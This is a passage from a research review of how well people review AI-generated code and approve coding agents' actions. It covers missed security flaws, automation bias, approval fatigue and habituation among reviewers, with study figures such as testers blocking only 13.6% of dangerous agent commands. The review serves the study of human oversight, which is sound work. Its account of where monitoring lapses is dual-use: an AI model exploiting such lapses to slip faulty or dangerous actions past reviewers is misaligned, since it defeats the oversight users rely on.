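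This is reassuring about the finished code but doesn't show how well the developers reviewed it. A careful developer whose model writes insecure code could hand in a website as secure as one from a careless developer whose model makes few mistakes. Researchers have to find out what the developers noticed to tell these cases apart.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers for *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. The two Java tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to get a user's permission to count the unread messages in a Gmail account. Each developer did one task with Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told the developers in advance that their code would be judged on security as well as on whether it worked.

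With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without AI. For example, when a program connects to a server, it should check that the name on the certificate the server presents is the name of the server it meant to reach. Otherwise an attacker with a certificate for a different site can pose as that server. All 44 developers produced a working connection, but none included this check.

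After each task, developers rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The table shows how many of the 22 in each group disagreed. All of them should have disagreed, because their solutions were insecure.

| Task | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 1 | 3 |
| Gmail permission | 2 | 5 |

The difference between the groups could be chance, so this is weak evidence that Copilot made people overconfident. It is better evidence that professionals often miss security faults in code they have just finished, whether they or Copilot wrote it. The measure is crude, though, because it counts a developer who chose the neutral answer as having noticed nothing, and treats someone who suspected one weakness the same as someone who could have listed them all. The standard was also so strict that nobody met it, and some of these developers may have known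 a safeguard was missing but thought it unnecessary in an exercise.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then observed 14 of them dealing with real flaws in code generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, between November 2025 and January 2026. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the model, although they had just spent part of an hour talking about it. Two caught a security problem that the task description had not mentioned.

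One engineer immediately saw a security weakness when reading the code. The task was to write the part of a website that updates a user's profile, and the generated code took the user's ID number from the message that the browser sent. Anyone could change another person's profile by putting that person's number in the message. A second engineer asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and learned about attacks that flood a site with requests. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses.

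This should not be read as a hit rate of 14%, because participants chose among three tasks, so they did not all face the same flaws, and nobody had made a complete list of the flaws. The stakes were also low. One engineer who was happy with the result said the same code would not have been good enough at work. But the participants were professionals whom the researchers had just reminded about security, and most of them left flaws in the code.

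The profile example also shows why comparing code with its specification may not be enough. The task description listed the user's number among the things the browser would send, so a reviewer who only checked the code against that description would have approved it. To find the fault, a reviewer had to ask who might send a false number, much as someone reading the upload function has to ask who chooses the file name.

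Researchers have also deliberately given developers insecure suggestions. Jost and colleagues report that in a study of 30 professional developers by Oh and colleagues, those given an assistant that had been tampered with were more likely to write insecure code. In an experiment by Serafini and colleagues with 76 participants, a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an outdated way of scrambling data that is unsafe for passwords, and many developers trusted it. Bappy and colleagues report that reminders about security reduced the use of insecure code, but *Helpful or Harmful?* adds that neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the tendency to rely too much on the chatbot.

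These experiments don't show how often developers reject safe code as insecure, because the researchers looked only for flaws that developers left in. That rate matters to the case for stricter security review at companies, since each false alarm adds to a review queue that is already too long.

### Repairing what somebody else generated

Programmers may leave a fault in the code even after learning about it. One developer in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment got the Gmail program working and then asked Copilot to review it for security problems. Copilot recommended encrypting the user's stored credentials, which would have addressed a real weakness. The developer read the advice and ended the task without changing anything.

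Some faults are also much harder to repair than others. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, describe a questionnaire in which most of the 34 practitioners and researchers considered such bugs moderately difficult to fix. They rated syntax errors the easiest and misunderstandings of the request the hardest. When the model misunderstands the request, the whole program solves the wrong problem, so the programmer usually has to rewrite much of it or start again with a new prompt.

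*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested the common fear that generated code is harder for other people to change. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, played consultants to a start-up whose recipe website worked but was badly written. A first group added a filter for the total time a recipe takes and repaired a known defect, some with AI assistants and some without. A second group then received these programs at random and, without AI, added a filter for the cost per serving.

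The second group took a median of 136 minutes when the earlier developer had used AI and 173 minutes when the earlier developer had not. Individual times ranged from under half an hour to 13 hours, so a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. In a further analysis, Borg and colleagues' best estimate was that developers who inherited code from a habitual AI user would finish 12% sooner, but the plausible range ran from 45% sooner to 32% later. The experiment makes it unlikely that AI-assisted code of this kind takes twice as long to change, but it could still take a fifth longer.

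The experiment also tested only part of a repair. The second group knew exactly what to add and had tests to confirm when they had succeeded, whereas someone repairing a hidden fault first has to find it. The generated code was also not typical of today's. The experiment took place in late 2024, Copilot was the most common assistant, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A person had decided how the pieces fitted together, and the client had asked for code that was easy to read and maintain.

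Among developers who used AI, 23% (nine people) introduced new duplicated code, compared with 11% (four people) of the others. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance. But duplication makes faults harder to correct later, because a programmer who repairs one copy may not know that the other exists.

### Are generated faults harder to see?

Some people think that generated code is harder to review than human code with the same number of faults. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) makes the argument most fully, drawing on psychology and on how language models work. If they are right, low hit rates are more worrying than they would be if they only reflected how hard it is to review any code.

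Spinellis begins by arguing that programmers who did not understand a complicated program used to be unable to change it successfully, which protected the program. An agent can now make the change for them, and if the tests pass, nothing forces them to discover that they don't understand the program. They have to judge their own understanding instead, which people often do badly. Spinellis cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the skill to see their shortcomings. Another example is the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In the original experiments, students thought they knew how everyday devices such as can openers worked until they had to explain them.

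According to this argument, faults in generated code are harder to notice than those in code written by people. A human programmer makes mistakes for many reasons, such as tiredness, a wrong assumption or a rule applied in the wrong place, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing them. A language model builds its output from likely continuations, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. People also tend to trust automated systems, which makes them less likely to notice the faults.

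Spinellis offers no measurements of reviewers, and the experiments support some parts of the argument better than others. The evidence is mixed on whether people can judge their own understanding. Oertel and colleagues' participants gave ratings that matched their performance fairly well, while most of Mousavi and colleagues' developers did not recognise that their code was insecure. These results are compatible, because people may be able to tell whether they can follow a program's logic but still be unaware of a danger they have never heard of.

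The claim that models produce plausible faults is harder to assess. Models do generate likely continuations of text, but a continuation is likely partly because a competent programmer would write it, so code that looks right usually is right. Human faults can also look plausible, since they looked fine to the person who wrote them.

Comparisons of generated and human bugs don't settle the question. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) mentions an analysis by Fan and colleagues in which code from Codex shared common mistakes with human code. Tambon and colleagues, however, described ten bug patterns that differed from human ones. The questionnaire that Gao and colleagues describe fits less well with Spinellis's view. Its respondents found most kinds of generated bug easy to identify. They had difficulty with misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions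 and forgotten special cases, which are the most like developers' own mistakes. If they are right, the faults that get past reviewers do look plausible, but they aren't peculiar to AI. But these are the opinions of 34 people about older models.

None of the experiments on finding faults directly compared faults made by people with faults made by current models. Oertel and colleagues planted the same sorts of error in every program, so they measured the effect of familiarity, not of plausibility. A direct test would mix real faults from both sources, hide the source from reviewers, and count how many of each kind they found.

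Even if faulty generated code doesn't look especially plausible, reviewers may find a smaller share of the faults as models improve, because the obvious ones disappear first. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 30% of the subtle ones. They find 72 and 6, or 78% of the total, and miss 22. Now suppose a better model makes only 10 obvious faults but still makes 20 subtle ones. The same reviewers, working just as carefully, find 9 and 6. That is only 50% of the total, although the number they miss has fallen to 15.

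The numbers are invented, but they show why a low hit rate isn't enough to decide whether human review is worth keeping. In the example, the software got safer while the reviewers appeared to get worse. The reviewers also read the same amount of code but removed only 15 faults instead of 78. A company might reasonably decide that review is no longer worth the cost for code that controls how a web page looks. But in code that handles payments or files from strangers, one of those 15 faults might be the most valuable one a reviewer finds all year.

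## Whether reviewers look closely enough

Most participants in the fault-finding experiments were making an effort. They knew that researchers were studying them, and some knew that the code contained errors. A reviewer at work isn't being watched, has no particular reason to expect a fault, and may only glance at a diff before approving it. Suppose a reviewer catches two-thirds of faults when reading closely, but reads only half of all changes closely and approves the rest without checking them. That reviewer catches only one-third of the faults.

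Lack of skill and lack of effort need different remedies. If the colleague who approved the upload function had never heard of directory traversal, another ten minutes with the code would probably not have helped, but training would. Most experienced programmers can work out that a second `invoice.pdf` overwrites the first, so a colleague who missed this probably hardly looked, and needed more time, fewer changes to review or a better reason to read them.

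### Watching a machine that is usually right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Kamalı and colleagues describe how it could spread through a review process. An agent writes a detailed description of a pull request and links it to the wrong bug report. The description looks authoritative, so the programmer approves it. Another agent then uses the link to pick a reviewer, who has the wrong expertise.

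The classic account of why people check machines badly is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses the operators of automated factories and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine in case it fails. But experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks, and operators won't watch it properly once it has worked for a long time. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

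Bainbridge also argues that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since it is unclear how the operator should decide which results to accept if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

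Code review is easier than the factory operator's job in that a reviewer can reread a diff or come back to it later, so the half-hour limit does not carry over directly. But watching an agent's output scroll past for an hour is much closer to the operator's job.

But rare failures discourage reviewers too. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to read a change closely, and a close reading catches two-thirds of faults. If one change in ten has a fault, the reviewer finds one for every 15 changes, or every five hours of reading. If one change in 200 has a fault, finding one takes 300 changes, or 100 hours. A reviewer who has found nothing for weeks may reasonably conclude that close reading is a waste of time. For some code that will be true, but a reviewer who stops reading closely loses the chance to notice if that changes.

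*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the problems Bainbridge described remained, even though the machines had become faster and more reliable.

### Code with a false label

In an eye-tracking experiment, people looked for longer at code that they thought AI wrote. They might have been expected to look less closely at it, if people relax when a machine is usually right.

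For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in Europe, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each practitioner reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers took the code, all of it written by people, from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects, then shortened it and planted faults and clumsy passages.

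Some passages carried a label that falsely attributed them to an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the date and the prompt. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Any difference in how the two groups looked at the passage therefore came from what they believed about the code.

Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to record fixations and saccades. A *fixation* is a pause of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, during which a person takes in what is there. A *saccade* is the quick jump to the next spot. Total fixation time measures how long someone spent on a passage. The researchers used saccade length to measure thoroughness, because short saccades suggest detailed reading and long ones suggest skimming.

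The label made people fixate for longer, mainly on complex code. It added about five seconds (33%) on a six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage, but made little difference on very short or simple passages. Saccades stayed the same length with or without the label, at roughly 85 to 110 pixels. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly.

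The second half of that conclusion depends on a narrow measure, saccade length. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace has examined it more thoroughly in the ordinary sense, but their saccades would be no shorter. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have been useful.

This experiment measured where people looked and for how long, but not whether they found the planted faults, so it cannot settle whether reviewers look closely enough. The researchers also told participants that they wouldn't assess performance. On the other hand, people may read more carefully than usual in a quiet room with an eye tracker. Even so, if 15 seconds was a 60% increase, people fixated on the 25-line passage for only about 25 seconds without the label, or one second per line.

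The interviews help explain the extra time. One game developer assumed that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason, but found the same complexity suspicious in an AI-written function. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check whether the tool had done what it was asked. Those who trusted AI more looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less looked for errors in the logic. In their policies, employers told participants to be careful with generated code but gave little guidance on how.

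A larger experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), found that labelling code as AI-assisted made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. In autumn 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, and the description of each change stated whether its author had used AI. This label was less conspicuous than the one in the eye-tracking experiment, and some engineers may have missed it. Others clearly noticed it, because 12% of the feedback on code labelled as AI-assisted mentioned AI, compared with 3% on the rest. The two experiments' results are compatible, since people can look at something for a few seconds longer and still judge it in the same way.

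The engineers did rate the same code higher when a label gave its author a senior job title. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants also said they reviewed changes from senior or familiar coworkers less thoroughly. If a company lets its senior engineers submit agent-written code under their own names, reviewers may therefore check that code less closely than the company expects.

### What reviewers do in real projects

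Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers relax as they get used to agents. They used AIDev, the public collection of agents' pull requests, to study 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of them between January and July 2025, writing 11,429 reviews in total. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
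|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no decision. The pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so a drop in size does not explain the change. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general either, because the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June.

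Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected them just as closely, whereas these reviewers also commented less. This argument is weak because comments are mostly about problems, so an equally careful reviewer leaves fewer comments on better code. The code may have improved, since the companies behind the agents updated them during those months and users may have learned to write better prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether it did.

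A follow-up with the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case that reviewers were bored. It confirmed the rise in approvals but found that the comments reviewers did write stayed about as long, specific and constructive as before.

However, agent-written pull requests have become more likely to receive human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of those merged by people had received none. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. The two findings can both be true, because this one is about whether anybody reviewed a change and the other is about how regular reviewers behaved. A project that makes review compulsory could easily get more reviews while its reviewers read less of the code.

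Public records are also a poor guide to how closely people look. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and most of the reviewed ones had only AI reviewers. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing the two kinds at similar rates, about 30% for the agents' and 31% for the human-written ones. A developer can also read every line and merge without commenting, or comment after reading almost nothing.

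The clearer difference was in what people wrote. In the same projects, about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on pull requests written by people. Someone who gives such an instruction may have studied the code closely or may only have seen that a check failed.

### Approving what an agent does

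All of this concerns code, but an agent can do damage before anyone opens a pull request. Suppose the agent building the upload page wants to clear out its test files and asks permission to run this command:

```text
rm -rf uploads/*
```

The command deletes the contents of the `uploads` folder without asking for confirmation. The folder might hold three holiday photographs on a programmer's laptop, but on the live site it would hold every customer's invoices. The diff would look the same in both cases because the uploaded files are not part of the code.

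Approving an agent's actions also takes a different kind of judgement from reviewing its code. A reviewer reads a diff after the agent has written the code and can return to it or reject it, while someone approving an action has to predict its effect, often in the middle of other work.

Wu and colleagues asked agent users about both checks. Over five weeks in August and September 2026, they received 583 submissions, 492 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 91 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take surveys. They discarded 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise invalid, including five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. They dropped another 251 because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast, taking less than 13 minutes when pilot participants typically took 24. They then inspected 38 of the rest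 by hand and removed seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

That left 203 people, about a third of the original submissions. Such strict screening probably removed some honest people who read quickly, and a bot that answered slowly could have passed it. But the main results were in the same direction for the LinkedIn and Prolific respondents, and the time limit had removed nobody from Prolific.

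Most respondents found agent-written code hard to review. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, 55% found large changes or changes to many files difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2% said reviewing agent-written code was generally not challenging.

About half of respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Yet 61% of this group often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

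The 61% figure needs careful reading because the survey asked about seven types of action and counted anyone who often approved at least one type without close review. For single types, the share of all respondents who did this ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. If the habits were independent, even a rate of 21% for every type would mean that 81% of respondents had at least one. The actual figure for all respondents was 64%, so the same people tend to have several of these habits. Quick approval can also be sensible for a familiar, harmless command. Still, the result gives companies a reason not to assume that their most careful code reviewers supervise their agents equally well.

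People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve, without careful review, four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But only 20% of respondents kept or examined a record of what their agents had done, so most would have little to consult if an action went wrong.

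Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. These self-reported correlations don't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, and only 46 respondents knew of none. Careless approval may also cause incidents, which the person responsible then knows about.

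People's responses to agents' permission requests are more worrying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. This proves little by itself, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. How often people block dangerous commands is a better test. According to the website Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's comparison blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

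Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was arguing for letting the classifier take over most approvals. People protecting their own files may also be more careful than testers. But the testers would have had to do several times better for manual approval to look like a serious safeguard. The decline over a session also fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

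### What developers say about their checking

Developers usually say they are careful. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 90% said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. But 64% also agreed that developers may rely on such code without proper testing, and 47% had seen the quality of code review fall. One respondent had sent out AI-generated code without review because of a deadline. Another developer said in a follow-up interview that they had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, still had not got to every file.

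These answers don't necessarily contradict one another, because "verify" can mean anything from reading each line to checking that the page loads. Small changes in the question also produce very different answers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as other pull requests. In the eye-tracking experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code the same way, one of them having decided that "it's all code". Yet these participants tended to give the labelled passages a little more attention, apparently without meaning to.

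People often don't know what they look at. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the profile picture on a pull request, but only 2% said they had. A manager who asks staff whether they review generated code carefully will therefore learn more about their intentions than about their reading, even if they answer honestly. None of these studies asked developers how closely they check and then watched the same people do their ordinary work, so we don't know how far their reports differ from their behavior.

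### Attempts to raise attention

Reviewers spend longer on a change when they are told it is important. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, gave 37 students six repairs to a Java program and labelled each one high or low priority, regardless of its real importance. The students spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority repairs and 406 on low-priority ones, an increase of 11%. They judged 70% of the high-priority repairs correctly and 63% of the others, a difference that could well be due to chance. They also rated the high-priority repairs higher for quality, and 68% of the students said that urgency had not affected their decisions.

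The extra time may have been worthwhile, but it would take a larger experiment to tell. Either way, a company could not rely on such labels for long, because if it marked every agent-written change as high priority, the label would soon become meaningless to reviewers.

Pointing reviewers to particular lines can draw their attention away from the rest of the code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers were given an AI review as a starting point. They concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. If an AI review of the upload function complained only about a vague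 variable name, a reviewer might correct that name without checking who chooses the uploaded file's name.

Companies can also require reviewers to produce something, such as a comment. Some of Butler and colleagues' engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers made at least one comment compulsory. They did this to get usable data, not to test whether it improved attention. Bainbridge's point about logs suggests that it might not, and a reviewer can satisfy the rule with a comment as trivial as a request for a blank line.

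Yu and colleagues suggest sharing agents' pull requests among more reviewers, and having a second person examine some changes after a long run of approvals. Neither idea has been tested on generated code, but the second would at least let a company estimate how much its reviewers miss.

The testers in Anthropic's comparison did worst after many approval requests, but even early in a session they let through about five of every six dangerous commands. Asking less often might keep people from getting worse, but a company that wants to protect its customers' invoices would do better to give the agent no access to them.

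## How much the reviewer's skill changes the result

Even an attentive reviewer can recognise only the kinds of fault they know about. Someone who can't read Python can't be expected to find a mistake by reading it, so skill must matter up to a point. It is less obvious how much an ordinary programmer would gain from five more years of experience, or whether an expert in one area is better than average at checking code in another. A company choosing reviewers by skill needs to know which skill to look for.

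### Beginners reading generated code

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students at Northeastern University whose only computing course had been introductory Python. In each of five tasks, the students read a short description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read a function written by the language model Code Llama and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. In half of the tasks the function had a bug, and the researchers had warned the students that it might.

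One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. In essence, a faulty version looked like this:

```python
words = [w[::-1] for w in words]
words.sort()
words = [w[::-1] for w in words]
```

Given `["live", "tap"]`, a correct function returns `["evil", "pat"]`. This one reverses the words again after sorting and returns `["live", "tap"]`. To find the error, a student has to know that `[::-1]` reverses a word, and one student had never seen two colons used like that. The student also has to follow all three lines instead of assuming that the function matches its description.

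Students passed a task only if all three of their predictions were right. They passed 59% of the descriptions but 32.5% of the functions (52 of 160). Even when they had understood the description, they passed the function only 42% of the time.

The scoring was so strict that a student who got 69% of individual predictions right would pass only about a third of the tasks, if each prediction was independent of the others. Predicting an output is also harder than rejecting bad code. Half of the students said they had seen a function that seemed wrong but whose output they couldn't predict. The 32.5% therefore doesn't measure the share of faults these students would catch, and they might have caught more than it suggests.

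Eighteen of the 32 students reported Python features they did not know, and 13 reported unfamiliar library functions. Seven had trouble with basic ideas, such as a function that calls itself. Automation bias probably contributed too. At least once, 29 students gave the same answer for the function as for the description when the function returned something else. Some may have misread the code and reached that answer by accident, and only three said they had assumed that the code worked. Assuming that the code worked would have given students the right answer whenever it was correct, which may partly explain why they did much better on correct code.

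The students' complaints about unfamiliar notation support writing simpler code for beginners. However, Zi and colleagues found that a function's complexity had no clear effect on how well students did, though their sample may have been too small to detect one. They also didn't test experienced programmers on the same tasks, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difficulty came from being a beginner.

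*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) compared people at different skill levels, but by survey. All 162 respondents practised *vibe coding*, which means asking a model for software, judging the result mainly by running it, and asking again if it is wrong. A third were professional developers, a third were novices, and a third had no programming training.

All three groups largely agreed that generated code is useful for a quick prototype but often flawed, and that it is liable to look right while behaving wrongly. They differed in how they dealt with this. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who admitted to never checking were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask for another attempt instead of looking for the fault, and to be confused when something broke.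 Professionals may exaggerate their checking because it is part of their job. Still, if beginners already know that generated code can be wrong, they need to learn where to look for faults, and another warning is unlikely to help them much.

### Years, skill and familiarity

Among people who can already program, those with more experience do not reliably get better results. In the fault-finding experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, participants rated their general programming skill from 1 to 5 and reported their years of professional experience. They took 37% less time per planted error found for each extra point of self-rated skill (plausible range 23% to 49%), but about 5% more time for each extra year of experience.

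The statistical model compares people who are alike in the other respects it includes, so the 5% applies to two people who give themselves the same skill rating. That figure doesn't show that experience makes people worse at finding errors. Someone who reaches a 4 after two years may learn faster than someone who reaches it after twelve. Students are also used to short exercises like these, while a senior developer may spend much of the week in meetings. The clock ran until participants submitted their answers, so anyone who double-checked looked slower.

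Skill usually rises with years of experience. By this model, someone who gained one point of skill over ten years would take about 5% longer per error, which is practically no change. Oertel and colleagues ran a second analysis that also included how well participants thought they understood their programs. The effect of years shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of skill stayed almost as large, so the skill result is more trustworthy.

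Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked people to explain code they had just produced, and found weak evidence that programming experience helps. Each extra year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.16, but the plausible range ran from 0.97 to 1.39. If someone has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the best estimate with five more years of experience is about 89%, but anything from 77% to 95% would fit the data.

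Job title and education made no clear difference either. This is weak evidence that they don't matter, because the researchers gave professionals harder tasks than students. Bachelor's students did almost as well with AI (82% correct answers on average) as without it (85%). The researchers think this was partly because some of the students' tasks left them few decisions to explain.

Familiarity with the code seems to matter about as much as general skill. In Oertel and colleagues' model, people took 63% less time per error in code they had written than in code they had never seen. Two extra points of self-rated skill reduced the time by 61%. A middling programmer who rates themselves 3 would therefore find errors in their own code about as fast as someone who rates themselves 5 would in unfamiliar code. This comparison overstates the benefit of familiarity, because people could spot some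 planted errors by remembering the original line. Still, it suggests that a company might gain little by handing a review to a more skilled programmer who has never seen the codebase.

None of these measures covers knowledge of security, which reviewers didn't need to find the planted errors. All the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment could make an encrypted connection work, but none checked the name on the server's certificate. Ordinary work may not teach security very well. When a function calculates the wrong grade, a user complains and the programmer learns from it, but a programmer whose function lets strangers overwrite files may hear nothing for years because nobody has tried it yet. Someone with twenty years of experience, a 5 for programming skill and a thorough knowledge of the company's website could still approve the upload function.

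### What one experienced developer caught

*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (Böckeler, 2025) describes in more detail what experience contributes. Böckeler works for the software consultancy Thoughtworks and has more than 20 years of programming experience. Böckeler used agents for several months, mostly to change existing programs, and listed the mistakes that needed correcting.

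Some of the problems were familiar. In one case, a Docker package, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, would not build. The agent blamed a setting for the type of processor and changed it. Böckeler had seen this failure many times and knew the real cause: the build was copying in libraries made for a different processor. A beginner could have found the cause eventually, but might first have tried several of the agent's useless fixes.

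When another build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit. The build may well have worked then, but nobody would have known why it needed so much memory, and a colleague would probably have had to find out later, unaware of the change. Only a reviewer who habitually looks for the cause of a problem, even after the symptom has gone, would object to this repair.

Other mistakes were visible only to someone who knew the codebase. The agent built a new page component, such as a menu or a button, when the site already had one. It also wrote something like this:

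```python
value = service_a.get_value()
service_b = ServiceB(service_a, value=value)
```

The second line passes `service_a` to `ServiceB`, so `ServiceB` can get the value from it. Also passing the value separately is unnecessary and makes the design harder to follow and change. Both lines work and are easy to read, so neither a beginner nor a test is likely to catch the problem.

The agents also wrote too many overlapping tests. If five tests check the same thing, one later change can break all five, but the extra tests look like diligence to a less experienced programmer. Böckeler found that long experience mattered most for mistakes like this, which cause no trouble at first but make the program harder to change weeks or months later.

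Not everything on the list took experience. Agents often misunderstood vague requests, and Böckeler thinks that anyone paying attention could have noticed.

This is one developer's account of agents from early 2025, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. It includes only the mistakes Böckeler noticed. None of them are security flaws, which could mean that the agents produced none or that Böckeler missed them. The account is useful because it shows how varied the necessary knowledge was, even for one person working mostly on ordinary web software.

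### Who does the checking in open-source projects

If experienced people are better at judging code, projects will tend to send them more code to review when everyone else starts producing more. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in Microsoft's open-source projects in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. When GitHub released a preview of its Copilot assistant in June 2021, it endorsed the tool for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not for others such as Java and C#. The researchers compared the two groups of languages from July 2020 to July 2022, across 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors. They defined *core* contributors as the quarter who had made the most commits before the preview.

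In the endorsed languages, the least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests than the comparison would predict. Core contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more *rework*, meaning commits added after the first submission.

Xu and colleagues conclude that less experienced people produced more, which left experts with more review and rework. This is plausible, but the numbers support it less well than the paper's title suggests. In the researchers' illustration, a core contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews can hardly take as long as 164 commits, so something else probably explains most of the fall. Core contributors opened only about nine fewer pull requests a year, so perhaps they saved their work in fewer, larger commits. The study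 also measured rework by project, so it can't show whether experts or the original contributors did it.

The researchers also could not see who used Copilot. GitHub restricted the preview mainly to employees of the two companies and maintainers of popular projects, so some of the contributors whose output rose most may not have had access. The tool was also an early autocomplete, far weaker than an agent.

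In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with agents. They ranked these people by commits per year since opening a GitHub account and compared the top and bottom halves. The less active half received 4.5 times as many review comments per pull request, waited about five times as long for a merge, and had a 31% lower acceptance rate.

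These ratios look dramatic partly because the averages are small. For routine chores, the less active half averaged 0.86 comments per pull request and the more active half 0.13. The measure of experience is also poor, as the researchers admit. It counts a veteran who rarely uses GitHub as inexperienced and someone who has generated thousands of commits with an agent as an expert. Very active people may also work more on their own projects, where they can merge a change quickly without anyone commenting.

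Asdaque and colleagues also read the 15 most heavily reviewed new features from the less active half, which are more informative about skill. One person had to adjust time limits over repeated commits because the code kept failing on the project's test server. Another added a way for users to send feedback to Sentry, an error-tracking tool, and struggled to make it fit the project's privacy rules. The second person mainly needed to know the codebase, which someone with thousands of commits elsewhere would also have had to learn.

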